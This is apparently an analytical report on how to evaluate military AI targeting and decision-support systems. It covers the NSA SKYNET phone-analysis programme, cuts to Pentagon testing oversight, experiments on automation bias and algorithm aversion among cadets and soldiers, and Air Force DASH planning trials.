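Suppose a system suggests 100 targets and a force strikes 40 of them. Later evidence confirms that 30 of the 40 were valid and five were mistakes, but leaves five unresolved. The force could report a precision of 30 out of 35, or 86%, or it could count the unresolved cases as correct and report 35 out of 40, or 88%. Across all 100 suggestions, however, the force knows only that at least 30 were right and at least five were wrong, so the true precision could be anywhere from 30% to 95%. The share of real targets that the system found is even less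 certain, because no one has counted the ones it missed.

Extra assumptions can narrow that range, but they are hard to check. Officers presumably approve the suggestions that look strongest, which would make the 40 they approved more accurate than the other 60. But investigators may look hardest at strikes that bring complaints, which would make the resolved cases less accurate than the unresolved ones.

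Measured accuracy can depend on how a force records the people it kills. If it counts everyone as a combatant unless someone proves otherwise, its measured precision will be close to 100% whatever the software does, and a model trained on those records will be trained on mistakes labelled as successes. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, records showed that US officials classified the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown". An evaluator would get three very different scores for the same strikes by leaving these people out, counting them as hits, or counting them as errors. The last option would follow Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which treats a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

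A partial remedy is to draw a random sample of the cases that the software passed over or officers rejected, and have people examine them independently. This takes fairly little effort for intelligence reports. Checking possible targets takes up drones and analysts that a commander would rather use elsewhere, but it doesn't require a strike.

### Judging a new ranking from old logs

Commercial engineers have a method for testing a new ranking without showing it to anyone. They reuse the logs of the old one and give extra weight to the occasions when it happened to do what the new one would do. This is called off-policy evaluation, and its basic formula is the inverse-propensity estimator:

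*V* = (1/*n*) × Σ *r*ᵢ × *q*(*a*ᵢ) / *p*(*a*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of logged visits, *a*ᵢ is the item the old tool displayed on visit *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the result (for example, 1 if the analyst found the item useful and 0 otherwise). *p*(*a*ᵢ) is the probability that the old tool would display that item in that situation, and *q*(*a*ᵢ) is the corresponding probability for the new tool. *V* estimates the average result the new tool would have had.

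Suppose the old tool chose between two reports at random, with probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Over 1,000 visits, it showed A 900 times and B 100 times, and analysts found A useful 450 times and B useful 60 times. A proposed new tool would show each report half the time, and its success rate can be estimated from these records without building it. Each useful result for A is weighted by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, and each useful result for B by 0.5/0.1, or 5. The estimate is (450 × 0.556 + 60 × 5) / 1,000, or 0.55, compared with 0.51 for the old tool.

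If the new tool shows B half the time and a third report, C, the other half, the log can't show how useful C is, because the old tool never displayed it. C adds nothing to the sum, so the estimate becomes 60 × 5 / 1,000, or 0.30, as if C were certain to be useless. The new tool's true score could be anywhere between 0.30 and 0.80, depending on how useful C is. Logging more visits with the old tool won't help, because it would still never display C. Engineers can use another model to estimate how useful C would have been, but the result for C then depends entirely on that model's estimate.

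The problem is milder when the old tool displayed an item very rarely. If B had appeared on 1% of visits, each success would get a weight of 50, and the result would depend on a handful of analysts.

The estimator therefore needs data from an old system that chose partly at random and recorded the probabilities. A tool that always sorts strike options by flight time and munition match shows the same option first every time, so its logs contain no evidence about the alternatives. An agency could shuffle a few places on a reading list with little harm, but shuffling strike options to get better data is much harder to justify. The result *r* is also often missing for targets.

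### How many clean cases are enough

A test with no errors at all proves less than people tend to think. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting *n* independent cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest error rate that is still compatible with such a run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred error-free cases show only that the error rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free cases, or about 4,700 cases if one of them contains an error.

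In an example from software security, the scanner described in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) raised no false alarms on 270 harmless add-ons for AI agents. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the true false-alarm rate at 1.1%, while the paper uses a slightly more cautious interval and gives 1.4%. The paper attributes the low rate partly to the harmless examples themselves, which the researchers generated to contain nothing malicious. The limit applies to add-ons like those, and real ones could be messier.

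Video frames from the same clip may not be independent. If 3,000 frames come from 30 clips of 100 frames each, and the model either recognises the truck throughout a clip or fails throughout, the test has only 30 independent cases and the upper limit is about 10%. Cases also have to be counted separately for each condition that might affect the result, because 3,000 error-free cases in summer don't show how well the model works in snow.

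Confirmed results from real operations accumulate slowly. If a headquarters strikes ten targets a day and later establishes the truth about one of each day's ten, it will need more than eight years to collect 3,000 confirmed cases, and it will almost certainly have replaced the software by then.

### SKYNET's seven couriers

SKYNET, an NSA project that searched phone records in Pakistan for couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, had several of these problems. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the agency's slides, dated June 2012. The project covered about 55 million phones that the agency had seen in Pakistan and that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The software compared 80 features of each phone's use and movement.

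The agency had seven known examples of couriers, each a phone number paired with a SIM identity. Its analysts held out one pair at a time, trained a model on the other six, and checked whether it could identify the one held out. For comparison, they took 100,000 random phones and assumed none belonged to a courier. Their best early model, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones at a setting that missed half of the couriers. The analysts then added training examples from agency reports that contained the word "courier", and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

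At a false-positive rate of 0.18%, the model would wrongly flag 99,000 of 55 million phones, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated. At 0.008%, it would wrongly flag 4,400. If the population included 1,000 real couriers, the model would find 500 of them, so about one flagged phone in 200 would belong to a courier at the higher rate and about one in ten at the lower. With only 100 couriers, the proportion would be about one in 90 even at the lower rate. The Reasoner's *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) calls overlooking this effect the base-rate fallacy and says it is hard to believe that an agency would make such an elementary mistake. It adds that many readers also found this implausible, and that the slides may show only part of the story.

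Judging by the slides, the agency seems to have worked from the top of a ranked list, looking at the best 100 or 500 phones, rather than treating everyone above a threshold as a courier. The base-rate objection therefore applies less strongly to what the agency did than to the false-alarm rates it advertised. A more serious problem is that there were only seven known pairs. If the analysts set the threshold at the score of the middle one, the true miss rate for similar couriers could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 82%, even if the seven were a random sample. They probably weren't, because these were the couriers the agency had already found.

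The same weakness affects the slides' other measure, mean reciprocal rank. A courier at the top of the list scores 1, one in second place 1/2 and one in tenth place 1/10, and the measure averages these scores. The final model scored 1/14. One courier in second place and six far down the list would produce about the same score. The model had scored slightly better, 1/9.9, before the analysts added the extra training examples.

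Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, also objected that there were very few known terrorists to train and test on. Ball said that if the agency had used the same records for both, its assessment of the model was worthless. The slides show that the analysts avoided this with the seven couriers by holding each pair out of training, but are less clear about the 100,000 random phones. A random forest can nearly memorise the examples it trains on, so if the analysts trained and tested on the same random phones, the measured false-alarm rate would be too low.

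For the full 55 million phones the agency had no list of correct answers, so it counted how many of the top-ranked phones were already "tasked", meaning under surveillance. Of the top 500, 21 were tasked, compared with 0.64 expected by chance, and the slides describe this as a sign of being on the right track. The result shows that the ranking wasn't random, but the chance figure implies that roughly 70,000 of the phones were tasked. That is far too many for all of them to belong to couriers, so the test measured how well the ranking agreed with the agency's existing suspicions. The numbers were also small. A single tasked phone in the earlier model's top 100 accounted for the sevenfold improvement over chance that the slides report.

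Whether a result counts as correct can depend on the source used to check it. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The Reasoner considered this an obvious false positive, since a reporter covering militants travels where militants are. But the slide also gives a number for Zaidan in TIDE, the US government's database of suspected terrorists. An evaluator who trusted the database would have counted him as a correct identification.

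Defenders of the programme reply that SKYNET may only have produced leads for analysts. Just Security considers it unlikely that officials chose targets from SKYNET alone, and more likely that they used phone analysis as one of several sources, as in Afghanistan. Popular Science says that nobody outside the agency knows how it used the results. An analyst deciding which phones to examine next expects most leads to go nowhere, so a list in which one phone in ten belongs to a courier, rather than one in 55,000, would be a great help.

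However, the reply makes accuracy depend on the later checks, which the slides do not describe. If an analyst examines each lead from scratch using other sources, they should reject most of the false ones. If a surveillance team starts watching someone because of a high score, and then interprets ordinary travel as suspicious, the checks are not independent and more of the errors will remain.

### Measuring the suggestion, the user and the mission

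Testing the model alone can't show how well the whole process works. Gadepally and colleagues observe that most measures of recommenders assess the perceived quality of the recommendations, and they call for additional measures of the user's experience and the system as a whole. For the whole system, they suggest measuring, for example, the time saved in reaching a decision and the change in the share of relevant documents among those an analyst reads. For targeting, measures of the whole system also have to include what happened on the ground.

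| Level | What an evaluator could measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Precision, share of real cases found, whether stated confidence matches results | Whether anyone noticed or believed the suggestion |
| User | How often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, fatigue, concentration, confidence | Whether the task was worth doing |
| Mission | Time saved, whether the operation achieved its aim, harm to civilians and friendly troops | How much the software contributed |

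Published figures come mostly from the top row of the table, including the recognition rates for Maven and the scores for plans in the Air Force's DASH experiments. A developer can produce these in an office with a labelled data set, whereas user-level measures require real officers and realistic time pressure. At the mission level, there are few comparable cases, and weather, intelligence and the enemy's choices all affect the result.

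A system can also improve on some measures while getting worse on another. Suppose a headquarters nominates ten targets a day and 90% of them are correct, so it makes one mistake a day. New software raises precision to 96% and lets the same staff nominate 100 targets a day. Precision and productivity have both risen, but so has the number of mistakes, from one a day to four. Whether the change was an improvement depends on what the 96 correct nominations achieved, which precision doesn't measure.

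Gadepally and colleagues suggest showing users a confidence figure, such as a probability, with each recommendation. An evaluator can check these figures by seeing whether about nine in ten of the suggestions marked 90% prove correct. This test would expose a system that assigns the same confidence to its good and bad suggestions. But the evaluator needs to know which suggestions proved correct, which is difficult for rejected targets because their outcomes are missing.

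### What officials require, and who is left to test

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, nominates targets or ranks courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, criticise this gap and recommend updating the directive. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing in the meantime. They also propose trials on simulated "military ranges" to check whether a system still follows its operators' intent under time pressure and when a conflict could escalate.

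The department's general test policies apply to software. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found these policies not fully consistent with leading practices in product development and made 13 recommendations. The practices include involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' feedback throughout. Repeated testing is probably the most important of these for a system whose past performance is a poor guide to its future performance.

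Europe has no requirement, only non-binding guidance for defence ministries. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes itself as "food for thought" from experts in industry, universities and defence ministries. Its recommendations include a standard evaluation framework for general-purpose AI in defence, shared attention to testing infrastructure, and a gradual move towards checking systems while they run.

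The US office best placed to demand realistic tests has lost much of its staff. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees how the armed services test weapon systems under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian posts to 30. It had 126 at the time, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gave a lower figure of 94 people in all before the cuts. In his memo, Hegseth wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of good systems to troops, and he projected savings of $300 million a year.

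GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO's summary doesn't identify any weapon that failed as a result. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that staffing later recovered in part.

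AI adds to the work of testing, and DOT&E's account of test resources names it among the fields in which the department must recruit and keep skilled people. A separate office, under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. GAO's October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the department had 378 reported uses of AI that February. In January 2026, the Pentagon had issued a strategy that gives priority to speed.

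Outsiders will also find it harder to check the results. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* at the end of August that the Pentagon was ending its public reports on weapons testing. The Pentagon says its cuts to the test office will save money, while critics expect costly mistakes. The Pentagon itself may have trouble seeing the evidence. Many of its AI systems are proprietary, and Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, question whether it can get the data it would need from the companies to monitor how well the systems perform.

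## Experiments on how people use machine advice

An agency cannot tell from a system's accuracy alone how good the resulting decisions are, because people can reject correct suggestions or accept wrong ones. Researchers have studied both mistakes, at first mostly with civilian volunteers and more recently with cadets, soldiers and intelligence analysts.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Acting on bad advice is an error of commission, while failing to act because the system raised no alarm is an error of omission. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than they are. Appropriate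 reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

### When a reviewer makes the results worse

*From Text to Trust* (2025) uses two common measures. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person accepts. Under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the person rejects.

Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A reviewer catches 20% of its errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers, so over-reliance is 80% and under-reliance is 5%. On average, the reviewer corrects two of the ten errors but overturns 4.5 of the 90 correct answers. Together they get 90 + 2 − 4.5 = 87.5 right, fewer than the system alone.

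More generally, let *a* be the system's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *o* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer overrides. Then

pair's accuracy = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

and the reviewer improves on the system only if

*c* / *o* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

If a system is 90% accurate, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one to improve on its accuracy. The table gives the share of errors a reviewer must catch to avoid lowering accuracy.

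| System's accuracy | If the reviewer overrides 5% of correct answers | If the reviewer overrides 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 95% | 95% | 19% |
| 99% | impossible | 99% |

The calculation assumes only two possible answers, so rejecting the wrong one always leaves the right one. But a commander who rejects the worst of six strike plans may still pick the second worst. The calculation also treats the reviewer's two rates as fixed, although people may become less watchful when errors are rare.

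For targeting, the most important assumption is that all errors are equally bad. If the 100 answers are target nominations, the reviewer in the example prevents two wrongful strikes but loses 4.5 valid targets. For anyone who thinks a wrongful strike is more than 2.25 times as bad as a missed target, the reviewer is worth having despite lowering the accuracy score.

Over-reliance, as defined above, doesn't show that the AI caused a mistake, since the person might have made the same one unaided. Many researchers therefore record a first answer, show the advice, and see whether the person switches. When the person and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and without further evidence it is better to side with whichever is usually more accurate. If a person is right 77% of the time and the two make their errors independently, an AI with 90% accuracy will be right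 in 73% of their disagreements, and an AI with 60% accuracy in 31%. To rely on the AI appropriately, the person has to know roughly how accurate both are.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries and at West Point

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a combat identification task. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then classified ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could then change their answer. The instructions described the aid either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still undergoing testing and training.

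People with the least background in AI had a 20% probability of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The difference was larger among participants with perfect practice scores, who switched about 20% of the time for a tested AI and 16% for an untested one.

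A switch is not necessarily a sign of automation bias, because switching from a wrong answer to a right one is good use of advice. In practice trials, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is more or less guessing has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested aid. Accepting it wouldn't have helped in this experiment, because the researchers made the advice right about half the time under either description of the aid, but participants had no way of knowing that.

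Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 civilians in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier pictures, where a careful viewer could verify the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0%. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after statistical adjustment.

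The difference in susceptibility may be even larger. Wrong advice can't mislead someone who has already given the same wrong answer, and the civilians probably often gave the same wrong answer as the AI, since they got 52% right in practice, compared with 77% for the cadets. If each group's first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, cadets abandoned a right answer in about 10% of the cases where the AI contradicted it, and civilians in about 35%.

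Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. Their counts don't seem to support this. They class 229 cadet trials as aversion, nearly nine in ten of the trials where the AI was right. But the cadets' practice scores suggest that most of their first answers were also right, so the 229 appear to include many trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet and there was no reason to switch. This doesn't affect the finding about wrong advice, but the experiment provides little evidence of how often cadets reject good advice.

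When an aid was described as well tested, cadets also switched nearly twice as often as when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both. An army would want its officers to give more weight to well-tested aids, but in this experiment the descriptions were unrelated to accuracy.

Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training in AI and military decision-making may explain the cadets' results, but they acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, ChatGPT appeared in between, and the cadets were much better at the task. The two groups still differed in a regression that adjusted for practice scores, AI background, age and sex.

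General trust in AI doesn't explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets scored 0.61 on a trust scale from 0 to 1, slightly above the civilians' 0.59, but followed wrong advice less than half as often. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys of military attitudes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about trusting AI in strategic decisions. Their answers help predict which systems officers will welcome, but may be a poor guide to whether officers would notice a wrong recommendation.

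### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports the largest recent experimental study of military personnel. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the study consisted of two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a real targeting system. The researchers found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

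In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, and complains that legal scholars often assume it without testing for it. He does not give the size of the gap, and he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

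The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers defer to a machine simply because it is a machine. It is weaker evidence that they would catch the machine's errors, because people who prefer human advice may still approve almost everything the machine recommends. If participants approved 90% of bad strikes recommended by an officer and 80% of those recommended by software, they would show algorithm aversion but still approve most of the software's bad recommendations.

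For the same reason, it is hard to say whether closing the gap was an improvement. According to the abstract, explanations led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. If the recommendations were sound, the explanations helped participants accept good advice. But participants needed to approve fewer of any unsound recommendations, and a higher overall approval rate can't show whether they did.

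The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions, so participants knew that no one would die as a result of their answers. A commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether people had behaved differently under observation, given reports that officers approved the Lavender system's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The survey and those reports could both be accurate, since an officer who is sceptical in a survey may still approve suggestions quickly when under orders and facing a long queue.

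### Australian cadets and labels on a video

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets play the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 short clips of an approaching stranger, who might be carrying a rifle or a camera, for example. The cadet could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, and the labels were sometimes wrong.

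The labels made no statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they saw themselves, and that the briefing's warning that labels could be wrong may have led them to ignore the labels.

However, the cadets' own judgement was much less accurate when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model (a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes), they imply that in the sharper version of the cabin clips cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when he had a rifle but only about 29% when he had a camera. A correct "camera" label should have been valuable in those camera clips. The cadets may therefore have relied too little on the labels, though the experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect. Even its most precise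 estimate is compatible with correct labels raising accuracy from, for example, 70% to 78%.

The identification experiments suggest that general statements about an aid's quality are a crude way to influence how much people rely on it. The description "extensively tested" had very little effect on the public and rather more on the cadets at West Point, while "may be wrong" possibly led the Australians to discard the aid completely. None of these descriptions included a figure for the aid's accuracy, which users would need to decide whether to prefer its judgement or their own.

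### SmartBook and the decline in checking

Intelligence analysts usually have time to check a suggestion, so it matters whether they keep doing it. Reddy, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied this in *SMARTBOOK*, using software that drafts situation reports from news articles. The software groups articles into events, generates strategic questions about each event and writes short answers with links to the sources. Ten intelligence analysts with government or military experience and two decision-makers from Canadian government boards tried it.

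The analysts began sceptically and examined the sources closely, but checked less as they became familiar with the tool and judged it reliable. By the end, eight of the ten analysts agreed that the information was accurate and reliable. Three felt no need for further research before trusting it, while three others did. Two said that their trust depended on how much harm wrong information could cause. The decision-makers also cared about sources, but cared more about speed and a convenient format. Like the analysts, operators in the Air Force's trials of planning software came to trust the software more as they used it.

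Checking less can be reasonable, because nobody has time to verify everything. But a few successful checks are weak evidence of reliability. By the rule of three, an analyst who checks 20 claims and finds no errors can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 15%.

SmartBook's citations were also weaker than the analysts' confidence might suggest. In an automated test, the cited passages fully supported only 69.2% of the sentences, and 64.7% of the citations were relevant. A sentence can be true even if its citation doesn't support it, and an expert who edited 94 of the summaries removed less than 2.5% of the text. However, the expert spent most of the effort adding evidence, and an analyst who had stopped opening the links would not have known where it was missing.

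Reddy and colleagues documented a change in behaviour among ten people, but did not show whether the change led to worse reports. They did not plant errors to see who would catch them, and had no comparison group working without the tool.

### Explanations, confidence scores and other remedies

Developers have attached explanations to automated advice since the early expert systems, largely to win users' trust, but they have tested the effects much less often. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, selected 217 studies from a search in 2016 and classed only 22 of them as evaluations.

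*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared explanations with another remedy, showing people the background information the AI had used. The 180 volunteers, recruited online, decided whether a space probe should attempt a landing on Mars. Ten times, each volunteer studied six charts, made a first decision, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. The AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions. One group saw information about weather, position and entry angle, another saw a one-sentence explanation of the AI's choice, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

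Volunteers with no extra help made the correct final decision about 70% of the time, compared with about 80% in the other three groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. Volunteers who saw only the explanation changed their answers to match the AI slightly more often, while those who saw the background information were better at identifying when the AI failed. A likely reason is that the explanation always supported the AI's choice, even when that choice was wrong, whereas knowing about the weather gave volunteers a way to check it.

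With help, volunteers improved to 80% accuracy overall. They accepted roughly 40% of the AI's wrong recommendations and rejected about 60%, so they must also have rejected about 7% of the right ones. They were therefore about nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. That ratio gives a large gain with a system that is right 60% of the time, but would only break even with one that is right 90% of the time.

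In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters labelled items with various kinds of AI assistance. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than raters with no help. For someone who would be right 70% of the time unaided, accuracy would fall to an estimated 52% or so, or to about 55% if a confidence score were added. Neither the verdict alone nor assistance without a verdict had a statistically significant effect, so the harm seems to have come from combining a wrong verdict with supporting material that made it more convincing. In *From Text to Trust*, by contrast, analysis written by a language model did not significantly change accuracy or reliance.

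The evidence for confidence scores is mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to an AI's advice and found that showing its confidence levels significantly increased people's reliance on it, while text explanations had only a minor, non-significant effect. But greater reliance is an improvement only if people rely on the AI mainly when it is right. Confidence scores can help them do this if the scores are lower when the AI is wrong. High scores on wrong answers will mislead people further.

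Another approach is to interrupt users and make them think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested this in AI-assisted writing. Some participants received prompts about the AI's assumptions, some received "what if" prompts, and others received both or neither. The assumption prompts led to significantly more accurate judgements of the AI's output than the "what if" prompts did, but no type of prompt did significantly better than having no prompts.

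A common recommendation is to decide before seeing the advice, which usefully leaves a record of the person's original judgement. But every participant in the Mars and aircraft experiments decided first, so those experiments can't show whether it helps. The aircraft experiments also can't isolate the effect of more time, because the time limits varied together with how much of the aircraft was hidden. People switched answers more often on the harder pictures, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice.

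The West Point result on training is the most encouraging, but none of these studies randomly assigned people to training. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve reflects how individuals change as they learn, a short introduction to AI could even make complete beginners rely on it too much before further training corrected this. Regular use alone may not help. In one task in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who used AI at least once a week accepted wrong advice 29.9% of the time, compared with 28.9% for people who used it about once a month.

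### From volunteers to trained staff

Experiments with volunteers on low-stakes tasks are useful for comparing designs. If an explanation persuades volunteers to accept wrong answers, designers should at least suspect that it could do the same to staff in a headquarters. The measured rates of over-reliance are much less likely to carry over, and some differences between volunteers and staff could raise those rates while others could lower them.

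In many of these experiments, the AI is wrong 40% or 50% of the time, so participants have reason to stay alert. A system in service would ideally be wrong far less often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People in experiments with ten trials and frequent errors are therefore probably more careful than they would be after a thousand correct suggestions. High stakes may instead make people more careful in service, as the Israeli results on collateral damage suggest.

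Expertise does not reliably protect against either mistake. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites one study in which inexperienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, and another in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

Experts can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but background information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's opinion and their own as independent, which is a mistake when both come from the same image. If two independent readers are each right 80% of the time and agree on a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally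 likely beforehand, there is a 94% chance that they are right. But if both are reacting to the same misleading shadow, their agreement adds almost no evidence. An intelligence officer who relies on the same drone feed as the software can make the same mistake.

In war, rejecting correct information can be as deadly as accepting false information. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding correct information from the ship's combat system.

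Experiments on individuals also leave out the organisation's influence. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the resulting errors come from senior officers' decisions rather than from the operator's bias. Neither better training for the operator nor a better explanation on the screen would fix such a rule.

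A force could test its own staff by planting known errors among the suggestions in realistic exercises and recording how many errors they catch and how many correct suggestions they reject. About 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate the catch rate to within ten percentage points. But if the errors are too frequent, staff will become unusually watchful and the measured catch rate will be too high. At one planted error in every 50 suggestions, the exercise would need 5,000 suggestions. That would take a lot of officers' time, but far less than learning the same thing from real strikes.

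## Trials of systems that propose courses of action

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has been testing planning software with serving battle managers, the people who assign aircraft and weapons to targets during an operation. It calls these trials the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. They usually last two weeks at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, where software teams write their tools while battle managers beside them comment. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions. Each of the first three trials dealt with one decision, and a later trial called MASH combined those three decisions.

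| Trial | Task for the software | People alone | Software, or people using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Recommend what could be done about a target | – | "Seven-fold" faster, with no more mistakes |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build full courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |
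| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in a chain | 1 tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 taskings in the same time |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and build courses of action | – | – |

ExecutiveGov reports that battle managers in DASH-1 worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* quotes the official conclusion that machine support can "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality". Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the crews used the software second. Having half the crews use the software first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

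### Ten plans in eight seconds

Six companies and one Air Force team built tools for DASH-2. Major General Robert Claude, who belongs to the group that leads the trials, gave reporters the figures in the table. As reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), those figures mean the machines produced about 400 times as many plans per minute as humans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the group, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster. The two ratios probably measure different things. The larger one counts plans as they leave the software, while the smaller one may include the time a person takes to read the plans and choose one.

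General Claude said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Breaking Defense describes such errors as subtle and says they take more expertise to correct. The general blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks.

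Henley is more favourable in the official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. She writes that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance" and that, in one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

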